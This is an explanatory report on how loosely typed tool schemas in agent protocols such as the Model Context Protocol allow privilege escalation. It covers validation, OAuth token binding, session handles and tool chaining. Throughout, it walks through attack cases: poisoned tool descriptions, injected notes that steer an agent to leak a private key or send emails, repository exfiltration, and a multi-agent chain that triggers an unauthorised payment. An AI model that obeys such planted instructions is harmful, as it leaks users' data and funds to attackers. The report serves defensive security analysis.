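# Untyped tool connections and privilege escalation in agent tool-use protocols

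## How agents connect to tools, and what "untyped" means

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by taking actions as well as writing text. The model can only output text, so it acts through tools, which are functions in other programs that the surrounding software runs when the model writes a request for them. A tool may read a file, query a database or send an email. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a shared format for offering tools to models and for calling them. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (Schlapbach, 2026) explains that without a shared protocol, every application needs its own connector for every tool. Three applications and three tools would then need nine connectors, rather than the six they need with a shared protocol.

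A tool runs with its own permissions. A file tool can open any file its operating-system account can open, and an email tool has access to someone's mailbox. Anyone who can add text to the model's input therefore has some chance of controlling how those permissions are used. The tool's description of a valid request partly protects against this. That description can be exact, but if it allows nearly any request, the connection is untyped.

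### One tool call, step by step

The Model Context Protocol (2026) architecture guide defines three participants in MCP. The host is the AI application, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. The server is the program that offers tools, whether it runs on the user's machine or a remote one. The client is a component inside the host that connects it to a server, and the host creates one client for each server. A third-party server is one written or run by someone other than the agent's user or operator.

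In a hypothetical example, Ana has a desktop assistant and has installed a third-party server with one tool, `read_note`, which opens a text file on her laptop and returns its contents. She asks the assistant to summarise Monday's meeting.

The host first reads its configuration, which Ana wrote or copied from the server's installation page, and then starts the server. Older versions of MCP opened with a handshake between client and server. The July 2026 revision dropped the handshake, and each request now carries its own version number and list of client capabilities (Model Context Protocol release announcement, 2026). The client and server normally send their names too, but each side chooses its own, and the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns implementers not to base security decisions on them.

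Next the client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with a definition of each tool. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), each definition includes a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which states what arguments the tool takes. The server's author supplies all of this, but doesn't always write it by hand. Beretta, Carlock and Pease show in *MCP Tools*, a guide from the software company Elastic, how the Python framework FastMCP derives the schema from a function's parameters. The server may also change its list after installation, so the definitions Ana looked over then may not be the ones in use a month later.

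The host then collects the definitions from every connected server into one registry and adds them to the model's context, the text the model reads before it writes anything. In Embrace The Red's *MCP*, a security researcher got Claude Desktop to print this part of its instructions, which contained tool descriptions and parameter names. The researcher then added a sentence to one tool's description telling the model to joke in a pirate's voice and not call the tool, and Claude complied. A server can thus steer the model even if the model never calls its tools. This is hard to reconcile with a design principle in the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), which says that servers should not be able to "see into" one another. Although the connections are separate, the definitions all appear in the same context, so a sentence from one server can refer to another server's tool.

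The model writes a call based on Ana's request, the server author's tool definitions and any documents it has already read in the conversation. The call consists of the tool name `read_note` and the arguments `{"path": "notes/monday.txt"}`. It contains no record of which source the path came from.

Depending on the host, Ana may now see a prompt to approve the call. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse, but Beretta and colleagues observe, without giving figures, that agent users have started approving calls indiscriminately. Once Ana approves, the client sends a `tools/call` request.

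The server opens the file with its own permissions. It receives the tool's name and arguments but usually none of the conversation, because MCP keeps the full history with the host. This protects Ana's privacy, but it also means the server can't distinguish a path she wanted from one a stranger planted. It can check only the argument itself and any credentials that came with the request.

Finally, the server returns the file's contents through the client to the context, where the model reads them to write its summary. Whoever took the notes wrote this text, and if Monday's notes came from a shared folder, that could be anyone with access to the folder. If the model responds with another call, the note-taker's words are part of what it uses to write the arguments.

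### Four schemas for one tool

Input schemas in MCP use JSON Schema, a language for describing data in JSON. JSON is a text format that writes an object as named values inside braces. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a working draft of an internet standard, defines a schema by the set of inputs it accepts, so a schema that accepts a smaller set is more restrictive. A program called a validator checks whether each input is in the set.

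The table shows four different descriptions of the input to `read_note`. In the examples, the file `/home/ana/.ssh/id_rsa` holds a private key that Ana uses to log in to other machines.

| Version | Input schema | Rejects, for example | Still accepts, for example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No schema | none | nothing | anything at all |
| Any object | `{"type": "object"}` | `"notes/monday.txt"` (a string outside any object) | `{"path": "/home/ana/.ssh/id_rsa", "delete": true}` |
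| Bare string | `{"type": "object", "properties": {"path": {"type": "string"}}, "required": ["path"]}` | `{"path": 7}` | `{"path": "/home/ana/.ssh/id_rsa"}` |
| Pattern | `{"type": "object", "properties": {"path": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^notes/[a-z0-9-]+[.]txt$"}}, "required": ["path"], "additionalProperties": false}` | `{"path": "/home/ana/.ssh/id_rsa"}` | `{"path": "notes/salaries.txt"}` |

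Without a schema, the model has to infer the argument from the tool's description, and a validator has nothing to check the call against. The equivalent in JSON Schema is the empty schema `{}`, which accepts any syntactically valid input. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server that omits the schema does not conform to the protocol. An MCP enhancement proposal, now final, keeps the rule that every input schema must declare an object at its root.

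The schema `{"type": "object"}` conforms to the Model Context Protocol specification, but it rules out only values that are not objects. The specification permits it for a tool with no parameters, but recommends adding `"additionalProperties": false` so that the schema accepts only the empty object. If a tool does read parameters, the bare schema lets a caller send any property under any name, and the tool's code must handle it. For example, if an earlier version of `read_note` had a `delete` option that its author forgot to remove, a caller could still use it.

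Typing the path as a string catches accidental mistakes, such as a number or a missing path. It does little against an attacker, because a path to Ana's key is also a valid string. Beretta and colleagues give a more extreme example, `run_shell_command`. Its only argument is a string that the server passes to the operating system to execute, so every possible command satisfies the schema. The string version of `read_note` also accepts an extra `delete` property, because additional properties are allowed unless the schema forbids them, according to the official JSON Schema guide.

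The version with a pattern adds a constraint, meaning a rule narrower than a basic type. It accepts one file name made of lower-case letters, digits and hyphens, inside the `notes` folder, and rejects the extra slashes and dots that would lead elsewhere. The author could instead list the permitted values with the keyword `enum`, but would have to update the list whenever Ana adds a note. The marks `^` and `$` tie the pattern to the start and end of the path. Without them, `/home/ben/notes/diary.txt` would pass, because JSON Schema only requires a match somewhere in the string. A pattern cannot check whether the person behind the call may read `notes/salaries.txt`, because under the draft by Dusseault and colleagues, a validation keyword may depend only on the schema and the input.

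An untyped connection has no schema, or has one that rejects almost nothing, such as `{"type": "object"}`. A loosely typed connection restricts values only to a basic type, such as string.

A schema can be valid without constraining anything, as `{}` is, because validity only means obeying the rules of the schema language. Some schemas also look stricter than they are. API Design Matters' *Master JSON Schema's Subtleties* points out that `"minimum": 0` does not by itself require a number; it limits numbers but lets any string through. A misspelt keyword, such as `patern` for `pattern`, has no effect, because validators following Dusseault and colleagues' draft treat unknown keywords as notes. The keyword `format`, which can label a string as an email address, is also mainly a note in their draft, and a validator may not enforce it. A survey that only counts tools with valid schemas will therefore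 overstate how many have restrictive ones.

### Inputs, outputs and effects

An input schema covers only what goes into a tool. MCP also lets a tool declare an output schema, but doesn't require one. Without an output schema, the host has no stated form to check a result against, and the result may be free text of any length. With one, a weather tool can declare that it returns the temperature as a number, which cannot contain a sentence of instructions. A string field can, so an output with a schema can still be as loosely typed as an input. `read_note` cannot avoid this, because its purpose is to return text that somebody wrote.

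Even tight schemas leave out a tool's effects. Neither schema specifies whether `read_note` only reads the file or also uploads a copy of it. In MCP, a server can describe how its tool behaves with annotations, which are optional labels such as `readOnlyHint`. The maintainers concede in a Model Context Protocol (2026) post on annotations that a server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway. By default, a tool without annotations is treated as one that may make destructive changes and reach outside systems, but clients differ in how strictly they apply this default, according to the same post.

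### The vocabulary of attack

*Privilege escalation* means that someone making a request gains the use of permissions they were never given. For example, an office trainee with no access to the payroll folder escalates privileges by getting an agent that runs under the finance director's account to share the folder's contents.

*Ambient authority* is authority that a program can use because of where it runs and under whose account, without the request identifying the permission it relies on. A server that runs under Ana's account can open her login key as readily as her notes. Local servers are prone to this because the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification has them take credentials from their environment instead of following its authorization rules for web connections. The opposite of ambient authority is a capability, a reference that itself carries permission for one thing. MCP servers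 often hand out identifiers, or handles, that resemble capabilities, such as one for a shopping basket or an open browser window. For servers that authenticate their callers, the MCP guidance is that "a handle is a name, not a capability", and that the server should check the caller's authorization every time.

A *confused deputy* is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988 with the story of a compiler that had permission to write usage statistics into a system directory. The same directory held the billing records. A user gave the billing file's name as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

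In *prompt injection*, a model reads text that contains instructions and follows them as if its user had given them. Beretta and colleagues describe a demonstration by the security firm Invariant Labs in which a stranger's post on a public code repository led an agent to copy material out of the owner's private repositories and publish it. *Tool poisoning* is prompt injection in a tool's definition. In another of their examples, the description of a tool named `daily_quote` contains an instruction to skim 0.5% from every payment the model makes with a different tool.

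A *taint-style vulnerability* is a flaw that lets untrusted input reach a sensitive operation without adequate checking. The tool `run_shell_command` has this flaw if an attacker can influence the command.

One incident can involve several of these. Suppose Monday's notes contain a prompt injection, an instruction to fetch `/home/ana/.ssh/id_rsa` and post it to a website. If the model follows it, the server that opens the key is a confused deputy using ambient authority, and once the key reaches the website, whoever wrote the instruction has escalated privileges. A validator accepts the call for the key under the bare-string schema but rejects it under the schema with the pattern.

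### Outside MCP

Beretta and colleagues note that function calling and ChatGPT's plugins predate MCP and that many of the same vulnerabilities apply to them. Embrace The Red demonstrates one in ChatGPT's Actions, which connect the chatbot to outside web services, by using a sentence in a service's interface description to control the chatbot's answer. In function calling, which model vendors such as OpenAI offer through their own interfaces, the application's developer supplies each tool's name, description and parameter schema, and the model writes the arguments. The main difference from MCP is who writes the definitions. A developer who exposes functions from the same application usually wrote the text that the model reads, whereas an MCP host picks up definitions while it runs, often from strangers.

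Protocols that connect agents to each other rely more on free text than protocols that connect agents to tools. In Google's Agent2Agent, an agent describes its skills in prose and lists the media types it accepts, and another agent can send it a request as an ordinary written message. The receiving agent acts with its own permissions, so it can become a confused deputy, as a tool server can.

Most of the published evidence nevertheless concerns MCP. Schlapbach calls it the de facto standard for connecting models to tools. AAIF, a Linux Foundation project, names Claude Desktop, Cursor and VS Code as applications that follow the same client specification. Researchers can therefore run one scanner over many public servers, or test one malicious server against several hosts. They mostly can't inspect the function definitions inside a company's private application.

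## What the Model Context Protocol requires

The current version of the MCP specification dates from 28 July 2026. According to the Model Context Protocol roadmap, the maintainers plan to release the next version on 30 March 2027, after dropping an earlier target of December 2026. The specification uses MUST for requirements, SHOULD for recommendations and MAY for options. Most of the rules that affect permissive schemas are either recommendations or requirements so broad that each developer decides what satisfies them.

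### Schemas, validation and annotations

The table sorts the rules on the tools page of the Model Context Protocol specification. The changes since November 2025, listed in the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), allow schemas to use a wider range of keywords but do not alter these rules.

| Subject | Duty | Recommendation | Option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input schema | Server gives every tool a valid schema | Server forbids extra properties if the tool has no parameters | Server adds constraints |
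| Arguments | Server validates all of them | Client shows them to the user before the call | |
| Output schema | Server returns structured results that fit any schema it declared | Client checks structured results against the schema | Server declares one |
| Results | Server sanitises them | Client validates them before the model reads them | |
| Annotations | Client treats them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server | | Server supplies them |

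Some of the specification's examples satisfy the rules on input schemas but constrain almost nothing. One tool, `execute_sql`, takes a region and a database query, both typed as strings with no further constraints, so its schema accepts any SQL statement. Another, `list_users`, needs no arguments, but its schema accepts any object, contrary to the page's recommendation.

Clients must discard a tool in one case, which concerns network routing. A server can label a parameter so that the client copies its value into a header of the web request, where network equipment can read it without reading the body. If the label is malformed, a client using MCP's web transport must drop the tool from its list. The page on tools has no such rule for a tool whose schema accepts any input.

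The March revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) already required servers to "validate all tool inputs", and the July revision keeps the same wording. Neither version defines validation. The developer of `run_shell_command` could check that the command is a string and claim to have complied, while a stricter reader would expect the server to reject commands that its users never need. Servers must also "implement proper access controls". For `read_note`, this presumably means checking whether the caller may read the file, but the specification leaves the developer to decide what counts as "proper".

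When a server rejects an argument, such as a badly formatted date, it should explain the fault in an error that the client passes to the model, so that the model can correct the call and try again. If the model is following an injected instruction, the explanation may also help it find an argument that the server will accept.

The rules on results also leave a gap, because an output schema covers only the structured part of a result. To support older clients, a server that returns structured data should also return the same data as text, but the specification's page on tools does not require clients to check that the two match. A host could validate a weather tool's temperature as a number and then give the model a text version that contains instructions. The maintainers acknowledge in their Model Context Protocol roadmap that returning both forms has confused developers and led to diverging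 implementations, and they plan to redesign this part of the interface.

In July the maintainers also allowed schemas to use any keyword from the 2020-12 version of JSON Schema, including keywords that combine several conditions. Authors can therefore write stricter schemas, such as one that requires a `reason` whenever `delete` is true. According to the Model Context Protocol proposal behind the change, clients built for earlier revisions may fail to validate schemas that use the newer keywords.

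Clients may rely on annotations only from a trusted server, and the page on tools doesn't explain how to decide which servers are trusted. Model Context Protocol (2025), the overview that accompanied the November revision, is more cautious, equating tools with arbitrary code execution and treating descriptions of a tool's behaviour in general as untrusted. It also says hosts "must" obtain the user's consent before invoking any tool, but the word is in lower case. The page on tools makes human approval a capitalised SHOULD, which a developer can cite to justify skipping the approval prompt.

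### Authorization and the binding of tokens

Authorization was optional in MCP in November 2025 and remained optional in July 2026, so a server can conform to the protocol even if anyone on the internet can call it without logging in. A server that uses a web transport and supports authorization should follow the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), which builds on OAuth, the standard behind most "log in with" buttons. Under OAuth, a separate authorization server asks the user for consent and issues an access token, a string that the client attaches to each request.

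Suppose Ana's employer runs a remote version of her notes tool at `notes.example.com`. Her client first calls it without a token. The server refuses the call and points the client to its authorization server. The client opens a browser, Ana logs in and consents, and the authorization server issues a token. The client's request for the token must name `notes.example.com` in a field called `resource`. The notes server must check that the token names it as the intended recipient and reject any token that doesn't.

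Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, says the `resource` field is meant to stop malicious servers from obtaining tokens intended for other services. den.dev's *Update To MCP Authorization Spec* gives the example of someone who searches the web for a travel-planning server and lands on a plausible-looking page. Since each server tells the client which authorization server to use, a fake server could send that person to their airline's real login page and collect a token that works at the airline. With the `resource` field, the token carries the fake server's address, and the airline rejects it. This protection works only if the authorization server supports the field, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), but clients must send the field whether or not it is supported.

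A server must not pass a client's token on to another service. If the notes server needs to fetch a file from a cloud drive, it must obtain a separate token for the drive. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, an undated draft guide, explains why. A service that accepts forwarded tokens may trust a request because it assumes the notes server has checked it. Its logs may attribute the request to the wrong party, which makes an incident harder to investigate. And if several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one of them can use that token to access the others.

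### Confused deputies and scope in the official guidance

The guide's section on confused deputies describes one attack on consent, which involves proxy servers that connect many MCP clients to a single outside service. Suppose Ana uses such a proxy to reach her calendar. The calendar's authorization server identifies the proxy by one fixed ID, and after Ana consents, it leaves a cookie in her browser to record that she approved the proxy. An attacker then registers his own client with the proxy, with his website as the return address, and sends Ana a link. When she clicks it, the authorization server finds the cookie and skips the consent screen. The proxy sends an authorization code to the attacker's website, and he exchanges it for a token that lets him use the calendar as Ana. To prevent this, the proxy must get Ana's approval for each client separately before it contacts the authorization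 server, and must show her the client's name, the permissions it requests and the return address.

These measures don't protect against a prompt injection that makes Ana's own agent ask for `notes/salaries.txt`. The request passes every check on the token because only its argument is wrong; the token is genuine and was issued to her for the right server.

A client can also become a confused deputy. While looking up where Ana should log in, it fetches web addresses that the server supplies. A malicious server can supply the internal address from which cloud machines obtain their credentials, and a client running in the cloud may fetch it and leak the reply. The guide recommends that clients block private network addresses, and it requires them to reject any login page address that doesn't use `http` or `https`. MCP has no comparable rule for tool arguments.

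*Scopes* are the named permissions in a token, such as `files:read`. A server should tell the client which scopes a request needs, and the client should ask for no more than those. If the server doesn't specify any, the client requests every scope the server advertises. The maintainers intend the advertised list to be minimal, but the guide lists publishing all possible scopes as a common mistake. If a server does this, a client that follows the fallback rule will request them all. When a later request needs more scopes, the client should ask for a token that combines them with its earlier ones, so a long-running agent tends to gain permissions as it works.

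A server may list only the tools that the caller's scopes permit, and it may decide from a call's arguments which scope the call needs. Ana's employer could require `files:read` for Monday's notes and a separate scope for salaries. However, the developer has to write that rule. The guide lists relying on a token's scopes without further checks on the server as another common mistake.

### Five revisions of the authorization rules

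| Revision | Main changes to authorization | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 | No framework; each implementer chose a method | Dhamsania |
| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1 | Dhamsania |
| June 2025 | Servers treated as OAuth resource servers; clients must name the server a token is for | Dhamsania; den.dev for the second change |
| November 2025 | A further way to find a server's authorization server; client metadata documents recommended | Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) for the first change; Dhamsania for the second |
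| July 2026 | Dynamic client registration deprecated; clients must check which authorization server answered, if the answer names it, and must not reuse credentials at another | Model Context Protocol |

The official changelogs support all of the July row and the first November change. The earlier rows depend mainly on Dhamsania's summary. *Dynamic client registration* lets any program obtain an identifier from an authorization server automatically, as the attacker did in the calendar example. With a *client metadata document*, the client instead uses a web address as its identifier and publishes a description of itself there.

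Clients must already validate the authorization server's identity whenever it is present in a field called `iss`, although Dhamsania describes this check as not yet mandatory and advises developers to adopt it early. Authorization servers should send the field but are not required to, and the maintainers expect a future revision to require it. If a server neither sends the field nor advertises support for it, the client has nothing to compare and may proceed.

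The framework also assumes that a person with a browser is available to give consent, as the maintainers write in their roadmap. Agents increasingly run in the cloud for users who aren't present, so existing servers rely on pasted keys and long-lived tokens.

### What the July 2026 revision left to implementers

Until July, a web server could open a session with a client and later recognise it by an identifier in the request header. An online shop could attach Ana's basket to her session without passing the identifier through the model. The July revision removed sessions, so the shop now returns a handle such as `bsk_a1b2c3` in the result of one tool call, and the model copies it into the arguments of the next. A handle is an ordinary string in the protocol, and a schema that checks its format will accept a stolen handle as well as Ana's own.

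The developer therefore has to write the check that connects a handle to its owner. The draft security guide recommends storing each handle with the identity from the caller's verified token, and rejecting the handle if anyone else presents it.

Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the revision moved enforcement from the protocol to developers. Kale, who builds agent systems on MCP, points out that anyone who can read or insert text in a conversation can obtain a handle, for instance by planting instructions in a support ticket. Backslash Security, a security vendor, gives the example of a malicious tool result containing instructions for the model to use the attacker's task identifier. Maxim Zavodchik of Akamai, which also sells security products, told SecurityWeek that critical security boundaries now depend entirely on developers.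 The same article also describes a separate problem with long-running tasks, in which an attacker can start a computationally intensive job with one small request and then disconnect.

The maintainers made the change mainly so that servers could handle more traffic. A remote server with sessions had to send each client back to the same machine or share session records between machines, whereas any machine can answer a request that carries everything it needs. The maintainers also write in the release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) that handles worked better than hidden session state because the model can see them and pass them between tools. Backslash lists this visibility as a weakness. Some of the changes should help security. Network gateways can now authorize a request by the tool name in its header, and servers without sessions can ask for confirmation during a call. A product head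 at the database company Supabase welcomed the confirmation step as a way to check with users before running a query that deletes data.

The critics' case is strongest where a server has no authorization. The specification's guidance describes a handle on such a server as "necessarily a bearer token", which anyone who holds it can use, and suggests long random values that expire. Randomness stops an attacker from guessing a handle but not from reading it in a conversation. Kale describes a planted handle as a valid credential, but this does not apply to a server that authenticates its callers and follows the guidance. That server would refuse Ana's handle if the attacker sent it. It would also refuse the attacker's handle if Ana sent it, which would block the attack in Backslash's example. An injection could still make Ana's agent misuse one of her own handles.

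Sessions were not safe by default either. The security guide for the November 2025 revision had a section on session hijacking, so developers already had to protect session identifiers. SiliconANGLE's *New MCP specification kills old risks but opens fresh attack surfaces* (2026) reports that Akamai's researchers said the new specification removed several older risks but also added new ones for developers to manage. These criticisms are based on analysis of the design and describe hypothetical attacks, so they don't show how often developers fail to check who owns a handle.

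### Duties that nobody can verify in another party

Ana's client sends the notes server a path and receives either text or an error. An error for `/home/ana/.ssh/id_rsa` shows that the server refused that path, but it might accept another spelling of the same path. A successful reply with Monday's notes is even weaker evidence of validation, because a server without any validation would return the same text. The client can read the server's input schema but can't verify that the server's code enforces it.

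How a server treats tokens is even harder to observe. A client must not send a server any token issued by an authorization server other than the server's own, so a compliant client can't test whether the server would reject one. The client also can't see whether the server forwards a genuine token to another service.

The operator of the notes server knows just as little about Ana's client. The operator can't see whether the client validated a result before the model read it, and a `tools/call` request contains no proof that a person saw or approved the arguments. The topics the maintainers list as still under discussion include a way to attest that a person is present. The client's identity can also be uncertain. A metadata document proves control of a web domain, but when the client runs on Ana's laptop, the document can't prove which program there receives the authorization code. Another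 program could use a well-known client's document, and Ana would see the familiar name on the consent screen.

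## What a type check can and cannot prevent

A validator checks an argument only against a schema. Whether a call would do harm also depends on who is asking, what they want done and what the tool will do with the argument. Let *A* be the inputs that a schema accepts, and let *S* be the inputs that are safe for a given caller and purpose. The exposure is *A* − *S*, the unsafe inputs that the schema accepts.

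Tightening a schema removes inputs from *A*, which reduces the exposure unless the new rule excludes only harmless inputs, such as a number where the tool needs a path. Tightening can also exclude inputs in *S*, and then the tool rejects calls that its users need.

### One file tool and three requests

Suppose Ana's account can open 200,000 files, 40 of which are notes whose names match the pattern in the strictest version of `read_note`. Her colleague Ben uses the same server and has permission to read 30 of those notes. The last three columns of the table count the exposed files, meaning those a call could name but that are unsafe for that request.

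| Version | Files a call can name | Ana wants Monday's notes (1 safe file) | Ana wants an index of all her notes (40 safe files) | Ben calls the tool (30 safe files) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No schema | 200,000 | 199,999 | 199,960 | 199,970 |
| Any object | 200,000 | 199,999 | 199,960 | 199,970 |
| Bare string | 200,000 | 199,999 | 199,960 | 199,970 |
| Pattern | 40 | 39 | 0 | 10 |

The first three versions expose the same files because they differ only in which malformed calls they reject. The pattern blocks access to every file outside the `notes` folder, including Ana's login key. If the server enforces the pattern, those files stay blocked regardless of what the model has read.

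With the same schema, 39, 0 or 10 files remain exposed, depending on the case. A better pattern wouldn't help, because a schema that accepts the 40 notes Ana needs for her index also accepts the ten that Ben may not read. Any schema that serves several callers must accept every input that any of them needs, so each caller can submit inputs that are safe only for another caller.

The server could send Ben his own schema, with an `enum` of his 30 notes. To build that list, it would have to know who Ben is and which notes he may read, so it would be doing an authorization check and writing the result into a schema. Ana's schema would still list all 40 notes even when she wanted only Monday's, because her purpose is in the conversation, which stays with the host.

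*S* can also change while the input stays the same. If someone with access to the folder replaces `monday.txt` with a link to `/home/ana/.ssh/id_rsa`, the path still fits the pattern, and a server that follows links will return the key. The pattern also rejects `notes/Q3_plan.txt` because of the capital letter and the underscore, even if Ana wrote that note herself.

### A valid address that belongs to an attacker

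Suppose Ana's agent also has a `send_email` tool that takes a recipient, subject and body. Monday's notes contain an instruction to send the summary to `minutes@example.net`, a mailbox the attacker owns. A validator that enforces the email format will correctly accept this address, because an address's format doesn't show who reads the mail.

Ana's employer could restrict recipients to its own domain, `example.com`, but that would block every message to a customer as well as this one. A list of approved recipients would allow messages to customers, but the agent could then send one customer another customer's invoice, since both addresses are on the list.

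*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends that an email tool distinguish drafts from sent messages, internal from external recipients, and approved recipients from those that the model inferred. A developer can separate drafting from sending by offering two tools, and can recognise internal recipients with a pattern. But a type check on the address string cannot show whether the model inferred it, because `minutes@example.net` is the same string whether Ana typed it or the model copied it out of the notes.

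The email body is even harder to constrain. Surapani and colleagues describe a `send_email` call that passes its type checks even though the body contains customer data from a different task. A schema can limit the body's length, but most people would have little use for an email tool that accepted only a few fixed texts.

Checking arguments protects a server from bad calls but does little to protect callers from a malicious server. An attacker who runs the server also writes its schema, and a strict schema may be more useful to the attacker than a loose one, because required parameters specify what the model must send. *MCPSECBENCH* (Yang, Wu and Chen, 2025), a set of test attacks on MCP, includes a tool with a parameter for the list of available tools. All three hosts tested filled it in when prompted to. Such calls match the schema, so a validator would not block them.

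### Schemas that are too wide, unenforced or inconsistent

A schema reduces the exposure only if the server's code applies it. Let *E* be the inputs the code will act on. The real exposure is then *E* − *S*, which can be large for three reasons.

The schema may be too wide. A server that enforces the schema of `execute_sql`, the specification's example, can still run any SQL statement. Surapani and colleagues give `send_message` and `execute_command` as typical cases of under-specification, where the schema puts no limits on the recipient or the query. But a wide schema doesn't prove that a tool is unsafe, because the code may apply checks that the schema omits, in which case *E* is smaller than *A*.

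Code can also fail on values that its schema permits. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) gives an example from the software project Apache APISIX, where a language-model service returned null in a content field. The interface allowed null, but the code that used the field did not handle it.

Alternatively, the schema may be narrow while the code ignores it. In *MCPGuard*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for such gaps in the official Python and TypeScript software development kits (SDKs), the libraries on which many developers build MCP clients and servers. They studied the schemas for MCP's own messages, not the input schemas of individual tools. For each constraint in the specification, their program looked for a matching check in the SDK and, if it found none, submitted a value that broke the constraint. For example, a server that asks the client's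 model for text can state how much cost matters on a scale from 0 to 1, but the Python SDK accepted a value of 1001.

Sun and colleagues confirmed 27 gaps of this kind, 11 in Python and 16 in TypeScript. Twenty-one concerned formats, mostly web addresses that the SDKs accepted as ordinary strings. The official MCP conformance suite found none of the gaps, and both SDKs passed all 42 of its applicable checks. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the suite relying on valid messages, which can't show whether an SDK would reject an invalid one.

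They then tested 32 public TypeScript servers, all of which accepted a malformed web address in two descriptive fields of the opening handshake. They also requested a resource, meaning a piece of data that a server offers, using a malformed identifier. Of the 21 servers that could handle the request, 15 rejected the identifier, five looked it up and found nothing, and one accepted it. Some deployments evidently add checks where the value matters. None of these probes gained access to anything, so they are evidence of missing validation, not of privilege escalation. They also concern the November 2025 revision of MCP.

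Finally, the model may see a different schema from the one the server applies. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026), a classification of MCP attacks and defences, calls this *schema inconsistency* and warns that an attacker could use it to bypass validation or trigger hidden functions. For example, the server might publish the pattern version of `read_note` while its code still accepts the old `delete` option. Ana would see a tool that appears only to read. A client that checked calls against the published schema would reject `delete`, but the specification requires the server to validate arguments, and an attacker who can reach the server directly can bypass Ana's client. The opposite mismatch, where the server accepts less than it publishes, mostly causes failed calls.

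A mismatch may be innocent. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) lists 16 issues in which developers registered tools incorrectly, including errors in schema structure and parameter definitions. *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) advises developers to keep old schemas working while clients migrate to a new version. A server that follows this advice will temporarily accept calls that its newest definition doesn't cover.

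Rostamzadeh and colleagues cite MCPSecBench in their definition of schema inconsistency, but in MCPSecBench, Yang and colleagues use the term for a different problem. Their schema is the configuration that tells a client how to connect to a server, and an outdated or malformed configuration makes the server unavailable. The 100% success rate they report for this attack therefore describes how three hosts handled broken configuration and is not evidence about mismatched tool definitions.

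### When tools combine

An agent has the combined authority of its servers. If Ana's notes server can only read files and her mail server can only send messages, her agent can do both. The model can also copy one tool's output into the next tool's arguments. Someone who can edit a shared note, and could previously change only that note, now has some chance of directing Ana's email through her agent.

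Suppose Ana connects three servers with eight tools each. One call can go to any of the 24 tools, and the next can go to any of the 16 tools on the other two servers, which makes 24 × 16 = 384 ordered pairs of tools on different servers. For *n* servers with *k* tools each, the number is *n*(*n* − 1)*k*², so a fourth server doubles it to 768. The number of possibilities grows faster for longer sequences. If each call can go to any of the original 24 tools, there are 24⁵ = 7,962,624 possible sequences of five calls.

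Most of the 384 pairs are harmless, such as a weather forecast followed by a calendar entry. If five of the tools read private data and three can send data out, at most 15 pairs consist of a private read followed by a send. Ana's employer could review them by hand, but to find them it would need to know what each tool does, which the input schemas don't show. The count also leaves out arguments, which determine whether one of these pairs sends out the salaries or just a lunch menu.

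Checking each tool call alone cannot establish that a sequence of calls is safe. Ana sometimes needs her agent to read `notes/salaries.txt` and sometimes needs it to email a customer. A checker that examines one call at a time and keeps no record of earlier calls must allow both, so it will also allow the agent to email a customer after reading the salaries. To keep the salaries from the customer, it would have to always block one of the two calls, and Ana would lose a legitimate use of her agent.

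The checker could search the email for text from the salaries file, but the agent may have paraphrased it. In *ChainCaps*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that reads a confidential document, summarises it and sends the summary to an outside address. Every call passes its permission check, and they call this *permission laundering*. *AGATE* (2026) explains that the individual operations can all be legitimate, and that their order, their arguments and who authorized them are what matter. A checker that tracked where each value came from, as information-flow control does, could tell Ana's ordinary email from the one that contains salaries.

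Surapani and colleagues trace a longer route to the same kind of harm:

1. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. One of the messages contains text that asks for a payment.
3. The agent passes the request to a second agent, which handles finance, and leaves out the fact that the task was read-only.
4. The finance agent calls a payment tool with valid credentials.
5. The payment service recognises the credentials and pays, because it has no way to see that the idea came from an email.

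Every argument in this chain could satisfy a strict schema. The payment tool might require a positive amount, a three-letter currency code and a correctly formatted account number, and the attacker can supply all of them.

Some combinations of tools do harm even when none of the tools sends data. Surapani and colleagues point out that a personal assistant that reads a calendar, location records, email and contacts may infer a relationship that none of those sources disclosed. They compare this to an old problem in database security, where someone assembles a protected fact from several permitted queries. Database defences such as auditing queries and adding noise to the answers don't transfer directly to agents that combine different tools through free text.

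MCP forbids at least one sequence of messages that are each valid on their own. A server can ask the user for information through the client, either with a form or by directing the user to a web address. If the client has declared support for forms only, the server must not send a web address. The schema permits both kinds of request, so recognising the violation requires knowing what the client declared earlier. Sun and colleagues found a check in SDK code that tested only whether the client supported such requests at all.

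These arguments apply beyond MCP. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) makes the same case for OpenAI's function calling and any other system that evaluates each tool's policy in isolation. These arguments establish that tools that look safe individually can be unsafe in combination, but not how often this happens.

### A security boundary or input hygiene?

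A *security boundary* is a check that holds even when an attacker controls everything on the other side. *Input hygiene* is a weaker check that keeps out malformed data and prevents accidents, but a careful attacker can get past it with input that follows its rules.

A validator returns the same result however persuasive the injected text is, which is one argument for treating typing as a boundary. Training can make a model less likely to follow such text, but Surapani and colleagues argue that even a failure rate of a few percent is too high for irreversible actions, because the attacker can try again. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) concludes that safer tool use depends less on how the model reads a tool's description than on interfaces that state what the tool can do and how far to trust it.

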